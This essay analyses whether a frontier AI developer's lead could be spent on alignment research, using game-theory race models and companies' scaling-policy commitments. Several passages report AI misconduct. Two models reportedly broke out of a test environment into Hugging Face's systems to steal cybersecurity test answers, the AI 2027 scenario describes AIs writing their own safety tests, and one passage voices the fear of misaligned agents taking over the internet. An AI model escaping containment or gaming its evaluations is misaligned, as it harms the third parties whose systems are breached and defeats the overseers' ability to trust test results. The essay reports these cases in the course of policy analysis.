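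Disagreement about how much AI will speed up safety research explains much of why estimates of the time needed range from months to decades. Suppose alignment needs 20 years of research at today's pace. If AI makes safety research four times faster, the work takes five years, which is longer than anyone's lead. If AI makes it sixteen times faster, the top of the range implied by the AI Futures Project's roadmap, the work takes 15 months. That is still longer than any company's lead, but a country with a year's lead would come close. People who agree about how hard alignment is can therefore still disagree about whether to use a lead to work on it.

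A survey could at least show how widely experts' estimates differ. In an online debate about Plan A, one of its defenders wrote that the important question is how the chance of successful alignment changes with the years of lead used, and that a group was trying to survey respected thinkers about it. The defender expected the chance to be much higher with years or decades of lead than with none. The group doesn't appear to have published any results.

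### What limits the use of time

More AI researchers don't always make the work go faster, because many experiments need a lot of computing power and take a fixed amount of time. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 each think about 50 times as fast as a person, yet overall progress is only about 50 times faster, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough chips to test all their ideas. Training a model of that size takes about three weeks. A company with a two-month lead could do two or three such runs in a row, and one with six months could do about eight. Either company can try many more ideas on small models, but the results may not hold for the large one.

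People also have to check what the AIs produce. OpenBrain has about ten experienced alignment researchers when the trouble starts, and they can't trust their AI assistants to tell a sound solution from one that merely looks sound. Trusting those assistants too much was part of how they got into difficulty. A standard formula from computing shows how much this matters:

**overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)**

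The share of the work that people have to do at their own pace limits how much AI can speed up research. If people do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest 100 times faster, research goes about 9 times as fast. Even if the AI worked 1,000 times faster, research would go just under 10 times as fast. If people do a fifth of the work, research can never go more than 5 times as fast. A leader planning a pause could gain more from hiring and briefing reviewers beforehand than from building faster AI researchers, since every week spent briefing them during the pause uses up a week of the lead.

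Knowing when the work is done may be harder still. As Irving points out, when a capability experiment fails, developers see that the model is weak and try again, but a serious alignment failure may be impossible to undo. A good safety record would take too long to build. To be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1.6 per cent a month, assessors would need about 186 months (more than 15 years) without a catastrophe, and every new model would restart the count.

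To judge whether they had spent enough time on alignment, developers would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests for deception and attempts to read a model's reasoning, and experts disagree about how much that evidence proves. In the scenario *AI 2027*, it is easy to find an expert who will call almost any method safe, and the Chinese company DeepCent adopts one that seems to work, because China's leaders want to believe it. After the American company OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, its test results look good, but AIs wrote most of the tests, and the alignment team can't agree on whether to trust the results. Some team members ask for more time, but the company goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

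## Whether a leader has reason to slow down

The plan's third premise is that a leader with time to spare will choose to slow down. Whether it does depends partly on what it stands to gain or lose. Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country leads the new world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10 per cent, and the world order ends up somewhere between one led by your country and one led by the rival.

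### A stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. Both therefore defect, although both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith's example need not work like that. Suppose a country values its own world order at 100, the rival's at 40, one in between at 70 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. These values are only an illustration, but they give the country the following expected payoffs:

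| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

The country does better to rush if its rival rushes and to wait if its rival waits, even without a treaty. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a group of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter will stay if the others do, but will run after a hare if the others seem likely to leave.

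Small changes in the assumptions turn this back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the country values the rival's world order at less than about 11, it does better by rushing even when the rival waits. The same is true if waiting lowers the risk of extinction only to 30 per cent instead of 10. Carlsmith claims only that people shouldn't assume the real incentives favour racing, not that they favour slowing down. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, also disputes the argument that "they" will build it if "we" don't, and has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the risk.

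The table leaves out the case where a leader uses its lead by slowing down and still finishes first. Suppose a leader going at full speed is sure to finish first, with a payoff of 50. If slowing down lowers the risk to 30 per cent and the leader still finishes first, its payoff rises to 70. If it slows down and the rival overtakes it, its payoff is 16. By these numbers, the leader should slow down as long as the chance of losing its lead is below about 37 per cent, even if the rival never slows down.

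### How the gap affects safety

A formal model also suggests that a large lead makes caution easier. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first.

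A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team wins safely. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. If the leader chooses safety s and is ahead by a gap d, the second team can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − d. Its payoff would then be about s − d, while letting the leader win would give it s × (1 − enmity). The leader can raise its safety until these two payoffs are equal, which gives:

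**leader's safety = capability gap / enmity**

With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If enmity is 0.5, the same gap allows a safety level of 0.6. A leader whose gap is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer together. More surprisingly, knowing more can also make it more dangerous. These are the chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2:

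| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

With two teams that know nothing, both choose complete safety. Any information can only reduce safety from there, since a team that learns it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. In other cases, more teams or more information can make the race safer. When capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When enmity is low and capability matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only about itself.

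The model supports the idea that a leader needs a comfortable margin, and companies that are weeks apart don't have one. But in the model each team chooses its level of safety once and never reacts to what the others do, while a real leader can slow down, see what happens and speed up again.

### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let companies react. Two companies each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and of society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Nobody is in danger while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a hazard that never falls, and may rise, as the distance grows. A disaster ends both companies' profits for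 good. Until then, each earns profits that grow with its own capability and shrink as its rival's grows:

**profit = e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)**

A company gains more from its own progress than it loses from its rival's, so a is larger than b. Profits therefore rise if both advance together.

In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant h whenever the leading company is above the threshold. Suppose the companies start level with each other and exactly on the threshold. They can race forever, or they can advance at speed g and stay on the threshold. Racing makes profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b) a year but adds the hazard h. If r is the rate at which companies discount future profits, then for each unit of current yearly profit:

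**value of pacing together = 1 / (r − g(a − b))**

**value of racing together = 1 / (r + h − (a − b))**

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when h is at least (1 − g)(a − b). If safety advances at half of full speed and a − b is 0.3, the threshold is 0.15 a year, or about a 14 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. The danger must be this high for pacing to be as profitable as racing because the companies in the model care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

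The formula compares two things the companies could do together, but it doesn't show that either company would keep to the better one by itself. Showing that requires an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which neither company can gain by departing alone. The paper proves results for two such sets. In the racing profile, both companies always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a company that is behind goes at full speed, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold and then waits until either safety or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level, they race if they are below the threshold, keep pace with it if they are on it, and pause if they are a little above it.

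The pacing profile is an equilibrium whenever the hazard is at least (1 − g)(a − b), the same cutoff as in the payoff comparison. But the racing profile remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)a, which is higher. With g = 0.5, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the regions are:

| Hazard per year | What the companies can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Racing; permanent pacing is not an equilibrium |
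| 0.15 to 0.25 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing; always racing is not an equilibrium |

If the hazard isn't constant, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

The middle region exists because slowing down alone costs a company more than slowing down together. A company that slows while its rival races loses the profit from its own progress, which depends on a. If the rival slows too, the company recovers the profit it would have lost to the rival's progress, so its net loss depends only on a − b. At a hazard of 0.2 and a discount rate of 0.4, pacing together is worth 4 years of current profit to each company, while racing is worth about 3.3. Both companies would prefer to pace, but they can still get stuck racing, like the two countries in the stag hunt.

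In one of the paper's examples, the value of slowing down depends on what the rival does next. A leader on the threshold slows down while its rival catches up. If both then pace, they are safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has only postponed the danger and has lost its lead, so slowing down is worth 0.3396 to it, against 0.3448 for racing at once. That difference of only 1.5 per cent is enough to stop a company that cares only about profit from slowing down.

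### A lead can be too large

In the pacing profile, the leader waits for its rival to catch up, giving up its lead in exchange for joint pacing. A large lead is therefore a reason not to slow down. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.2, a leader on the threshold waits only if its lead is less than about 15 months of full-speed progress. With a larger lead, it does better by racing forever.

This is the opposite of the 2013 result, in which a larger gap made the leader safer. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish ends the race, so a leader that is far enough ahead can be careful and still win everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finish. The leader earns more for as long as it is ahead, and it loses that advantage by waiting. A developer that expects superintelligence to settle the competition is closer to Armstrong's model, and one that expects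 years of selling slightly better products than its competitors is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's.

A company can also start slowing down too late, because companies above the threshold still face state hazard while they wait. By the same numbers, two evenly matched companies that are more than about three and a half months of full-speed progress above the threshold would rather keep racing than wait the seven months that safety needs to catch up. A company that wants to still be willing to stop when it matters therefore has a reason to begin slowing down before its systems are clearly dangerous.

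Faster safety progress helps by lowering both hazard cutoffs, which fall by half if g rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But in this model the companies can't affect the speed of safety progress, so the leader can't use its lead to speed up alignment research. Adding that possibility would give the leader another reason to slow down, so the model may understate the case for doing so.

### Hidden progress

We have assumed so far that each company can see everything the other can do, including with unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the new capability is hidden from the rival and brings neither profit nor risk.

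A company that has promised to pace can now race in secret for the length of the lag, until its rival notices and starts racing too. By then the company has a lead of (1 − g) times the lag, which it keeps until disaster strikes. A longer lag therefore makes it more tempting to break the promise.

The effect of the lag depends on how dangerous racing is. With the same numbers as before, companies can't sustain pacing at all if the hazard is below 0.15 a year, and they can sustain it whatever the lag if the hazard is above 0.25. Between these cutoffs, pacing breaks down if the lag is too long. The limit is about five months at a hazard of 0.16 and about two and a half years at 0.2. So hidden progress does the most harm when companies are only slightly better off pacing than racing.

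A company may therefore benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR work inside the company, which would shorten the time before a rival learned of a secret race. But they assume that an undeployed model carries no risk, which is doubtful because a company automating its research would rely on undeployed models.

### When stopping is hard to see

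*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, models companies that stop for good. It begins with an exchange from January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so, and Amodei agreed. In this model the hazard comes only from advancing, so it disappears once both companies have stopped. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point at which a company would stop if its rival's progress were frozen. A company that stops there can count on its rival to do the same, because the rival has nothing more to gain by continuing.

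If news of a stop travels slowly, the company that stops first loses ground and still faces the danger from its rival's progress. With a long enough delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. In the paper's illustration, the average delay must exceed 15 years for this to happen, if the unit of time is a year. But the illustration assumes a hazard of 1 a year, which makes a catastrophe about 63 per cent likely in the first year of racing. If the hazard were smaller, a shorter delay would be enough to make racing forever an equilibrium.

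Distrust makes stopping much harder. Suppose each company thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. If the chance that the rival is willing to stop is too low, both companies race in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better. In the same illustration, suppose each company gives its rival an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop:

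| Average time to notice a stop | What willing companies can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Stop together at an agreed time, or race forever |
| About 7 months to 2.3 years | Only race |
| Less than about 7 months | Stop first and expect a willing rival to follow |

If a company can learn moderately quickly that its rival has stopped, it loses little by racing until it has proof. If both companies do this, neither stops. When the news travels even faster, a company can stop first without losing much, because a willing rival will soon follow.

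This partly explains why more information increases the danger in the 2013 model and can reduce it in these newer ones. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can't respond to one another, so they use information only to decide how much risk to take. When companies can respond, learning of one company's restraint can also lead another to hold back. A leader planning a slowdown gains more from revealing that it has slowed down than from telling rivals how narrow its lead was.

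### The commercial prize

A company that slows down also becomes less likely to end up as the market leader. Gan (2026) measures this effect in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using the 18-month scenario from his other papers. Three companies start level, and each chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one company wins a prize worth half the industry's total value, and arriving a month before a rival improves a company's odds against that rival by about 8 per cent.

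Gan works out how much hazard a month of delay has to remove before a company accepts it. For N companies:

**racing company's hurdle = N × r + k × (N − 1) × p**

Here r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), k is how strongly the prize rewards an early arrival (0.075) and p is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). With three companies, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month. The factor N appears because each company carries a third of the total hazard but gets the full benefit of its speed. If one rule set the same research share for all three companies, the hurdle would be r, or 0.25 per cent a month, since some company would win the prize anyway.

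Under the common rule, the companies would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent instead of 75. Most of the difference comes from competition to win the prize by arriving early. If arriving early didn't help a company win, even companies choosing separately would slow down enough to lower the risk to 12 per cent.

If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down a little, putting 35 per cent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the common rule would achieve. By Gan's formula for the prize, the careful company's chance of winning falls from one in three to about 1 per cent.

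That is closer to dropping out of the race than to using up a lead, because the company had no lead. The same formula gives a rough estimate of what a company with a lead would lose by slowing down. A company a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of the prize. Using up the whole lead would reduce that to 33 per cent and lower the company's expected value by about a quarter. To make up for this, the slowdown would have to remove about two thirds of the hazard that the company's own systems add. In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause at the start removes about 63 per cent if the company keeps safety at its usual 5 per cent of computing power, which isn't quite enough. It removes about 88 per cent if the company also moves the computing power it uses for capabilities to safety, which would make the pause worthwhile even for a company that cared only about its own value.

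Gan assumed that racing companies would put half of their computing power into capability research, then calculated how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for them to do so. His figures show what could explain a race at that speed, but they aren't evidence that the real prize is so strong. They also depend on the risk at full speed. If that risk is 25 per cent instead of 75, the racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

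More competitors mostly make restraint harder. In Gan's model, two companies would put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research, three would put in 50 and four would put in 95, the most the model allows. This assumes that an extra company doesn't add to the total hazard at a given speed. If each company brings its own hazard, research shares can fall as companies enter, although the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, total resources are fixed, and a more divided industry shifts them from safety to speed. They also find that above a certain market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

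Gan finds that complete openness would remove the incentive to race. If every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each company's research would increase a risk they all shared. Companies would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would help foreign rivals. Openness would also remove the option of using a lead to buy time, as Bostrom argued in 2017.

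### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the bleakest account of the incentives. Two countries race to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes nearly everything. If the system is misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe. Let q be the chance that the system is safe, V its value, D the cost of a catastrophe and I the cost of building the system. If the winner takes everything:

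**value of deploying first = qV − (1 − q)D − I**

**value of letting the rival deploy = −(1 − q)D**

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels out and the country deploys whenever qV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of being safe, V is 10, D is 30 and I is 1. Deploying first is worth −11 and letting the rival deploy is worth −15, so the country deploys a system that it expects to leave it worse off than if nobody had built one. If D rises to 300, both figures become much worse but the difference is still 4. Tan calls the range of cases where this happens the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

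The race becomes more intense when a country thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. The country then has a further reason to go first, worth D times the difference between the two chances of success, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Carlsmith's example also includes this premium, with a 50 per cent risk from the country's own system and a 60 per cent risk from the rival's. The people most worried about AI can therefore have the strongest reason to race, if they trust themselves more than their competitors.

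All this assumes that if one country waits, the other will immediately deploy an equally dangerous system, which is false when one country has a real lead. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival won't be able to deploy for a long time, Tan concludes that the leader can ignore the pressure and put safety first. In the example, if the leader uses the time to raise the chance of a safe system from 50 to 90 per cent, the value of deploying rises from −11 to 5.

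So even this model gives a leader a reason to slow down while its lead is secure, but that reason disappears as the rival gets close. Tan also warns that a country that sees it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Making second place less terrible would help with both problems. If the winner had to share the gains equally, for instance, neither side would have any reason to rush. Monitoring alone can reassure a leader early on and still trigger a rush near the end.

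### What waiting achieves

The models reach different results mainly because they use different assumptions about what happens when the leader waits. If waiting makes the leader's own system safer and that system settles the race, a secure lead is a strong reason to slow down. A leader also has reason to wait if its rival will slow down in response. But if the rival arrives with an equally dangerous system, the leader loses the prize and still faces the catastrophe. The leader's incentive to slow down therefore depends on the plan's second and fifth premises, that the lead lasts and that the rival doesn't recreate the danger.

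There is a little evidence about how people behave in such a position. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers in a game where each player repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference to behaviour, and neither did players' general attitudes to risk.

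The other player's behavior mattered more. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. When both had played safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This is weak evidence that a comfortable leader takes fewer risks. The researchers looked for the pattern only after their main predictions had failed, and it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. It also seems to disappear among players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves, and a company that has raced into the lead seems more like those players. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and everyone else.

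### A leader who does not believe in the danger

In these models, every reason for restraint depends on the leader's estimate of the risk, not the true risk. Suppose the true hazard in Fudenberg and Koh's example is 0.3 a year, high enough that always racing wouldn't be an equilibrium for two well-informed companies. A leader who thinks the hazard is 0.02 will still race, because racing is more profitable on that estimate. As Carlsmith points out, such a leader would race even if everyone else waited, so it isn't playing a stag hunt. It would also rather have everyone race than have everyone slow down, so it isn't in a prisoner's dilemma either. Better monitoring or a credible promise from its rival wouldn't persuade it to slow down. Only evidence about the danger or a rule it had to obey might make it do so.

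A worried leader also has less reason to slow down if the follower is the sceptic. In the same example, when the rival always races, the leader gains from slowing only if it thinks the hazard is above 0.25 a year, rather than 0.15. Even then, the benefit lasts only until the rival passes the leader.

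## What leading companies have promised

A company can promise in advance to slow down, since it may not want to when the time comes. The value of such a promise depends on what triggers it, who decides whether the trigger has been met, whether the promise lapses when rivals get close, and how easily the company can rewrite it.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 Charter, recorded in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

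OpenAI's promise to drop out of the race could have been very useful to a careful leader. Suppose a company is six weeks ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI stops competing and contributes its researchers and chips, the company can slow down for up to eight months instead of six weeks.

But the terms were loose. OpenAI would have decided whether a competitor was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI, and few companies trust a competitor more than they trust themselves. The two-year trigger is also hard to apply when the top companies are weeks apart. If one of them has an even chance of building AGI within two years, the others probably do too, and each can argue that it will get there first.

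There is no public report that OpenAI ever invoked the clause. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the clause, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside. Altman wrote that month that the answer to the dangerous lure of AGI was to share the technology widely, so that nobody held the "ring of power". That aim fits badly with helping a single project finish first. By then the two-year condition was no longer remote, since Amodei had suggested a year earlier that extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

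### Anthropic's original undertaking

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each pairing a degree of capability with the safeguards it required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

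The policy required Anthropic to wait whenever its models got ahead of its safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. If the safeguards for a new level had taken a year to build, and the nearest rival had needed six weeks to catch up, Anthropic would still have had to wait the full year. The policy could therefore have required it to stop competing at the frontier.

But Anthropic could change the policy, and it had issued nine versions by July 2026. Some changes loosened it. Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. In May 2025 it also stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, saying the threats in question didn't warrant it.

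### What the policy says now

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. News reports described it as the end of Anthropic's promise to pause, which is only partly right. The version in force since 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
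| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Competitors are close, and at least one lacks a strong safety argument | No commitment to delay |

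The last row is inferred from what the other three omit. Even in that case, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing, and version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop even if rivals overtook it. It now promises to delay only if it is well ahead, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In the first case, it is committing to give up some of its lead.

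The promise will be hard to trigger. "Highly capable" means that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress has accelerated dramatically. To meet the second test, Anthropic would have to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and also at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

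The July revision clarified that this test measures the overall pace of progress, not AI's share of it. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old rate as other sources of improvement ran out, but AI tools doubled it back to that rate. AI would then account for half of all progress, but the pace would be unchanged and the test would not be met. Anthropic excludes this case because such a trend might well continue without speeding up. It also admits that the threshold has been difficult to define.

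Anthropic's duty to delay also depends on having "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Such evidence would be hard to get because the top American companies are so close together and keep their strongest systems private. The standard for ending a delay is lower, since Anthropic can resume as soon as it stops believing that its lead is significant. The policy doesn't define "significant" or "soon" in months. If Anthropic is unsure how far ahead it is, it has no duty to start a delay and may have grounds to end one.

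### Who decides, and who can change the rules

The appendix names no one to judge whether Anthropic has a lead. The company expects that it will often lack the information it needs and will rely on its best judgement. In general, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how development should proceed. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors.

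The board and the trust have a stronger role when Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because its systems add little to the danger that other companies are already creating. In that case, both must explicitly approve the risk report. A company in a close race would probably use this argument.

The same two executives must propose any change to the policy, and the board must approve it. The board has to consult the trust but doesn't need its consent. Anthropic must publish the new version but can wait until the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

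### The case for the rewrite and the case against

Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do together. It says that if one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

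This is a good argument against a long pause by a company with no lead, but a much weaker one against a pause too short for anyone to overtake the company pausing. That may be why the company kept a promise for that case.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. He treats the change as a question of trust. Karnofsky, who argued for rewriting the policy, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals that the company doesn't promise to meet.

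The objection about trust also applies to the new promise. Anthropic acknowledged in the rewrite that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue. It removed the old commitment because it expected that situation, so it might also remove the promise to use a lead for alignment work shortly before keeping it would require a sacrifice. However, a company is more likely to keep a promise it still believes in, and Anthropic's stated reasons for dropping the old commitment don't apply when it is far ahead.

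### Other companies' thresholds

Google DeepMind made its promises conditional earlier. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, allowed for pausing development or deployment if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version added that Google's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It had no separate rule for when Google was ahead, so a large lead would have created no extra duty to wait.

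In 2025 Meta and OpenAI both made promises that, as worded, did not depend on what rivals did. Meta said it would stop developing an AI that reached a "critical" level of risk the company could not reduce, and OpenAI said it would halt development at its own "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders quoted both promises. Sanders also quoted Anthropic's 2023 pledge, which the company had already replaced, and told the three companies' chief executives to keep their word and pause.

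The letter followed a serious failure of control that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several outside experts thought this might mean that OpenAI had reached its published critical threshold, but only OpenAI could apply the threshold, and a week later it had not confirmed that it had been reached. In August, OpenAI invoked the threshold for a different model, Astra, during a slowdown of its own.

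### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists senior signatories including Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

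The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would let the world control the pace of automated AI development. They neither asked any company to slow down immediately nor promised to slow down themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

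Some signatories had a very mild slowdown in mind. The policy writer Dean Ball, for example, described a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. Others were far more worried. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent. He wanted to use extra time for better interpretability, outside audits and automated alignment research, among other things.

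The signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Geoffrey Irving disagreed. He thought the danger had become so great that nobody at a frontier company could rationally continue capability research, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz didn't go that far, but was less sure than he had been two weeks before.

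### Amodei's September essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the statement he had signed, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in made him fear that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over the whole internet.

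He had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that current models are so informative that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the company trains its models.
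2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with close attention to whether anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone, and did not promise to slow down by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. A pause would change the front-runner only if it outlasted the company's lead, so the remark suggests that Anthropic didn't think it had the kind of lead its own policy would require it to use.

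Amodei also set the condition that coordinated pacing should give developers time without sacrificing America's lead over China. By the catch-up formula, this is possible if China is slower. If China moved at two thirds of America's full speed, the United States could slow to the same rate and keep its whole lead. Two years of progress would then take three, which gains the extra year. If China could match America's full speed without American help, any American slowdown would use up some of the lead and violate Amodei's condition.

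In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed talks with China alongside continued export controls, which would help keep China's AI progress slower. He still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. However, he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

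In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. If a narrow Chinese lead would be tolerable, the United States could slow down for longer than Amodei's condition allows.

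### What could make a promise binding

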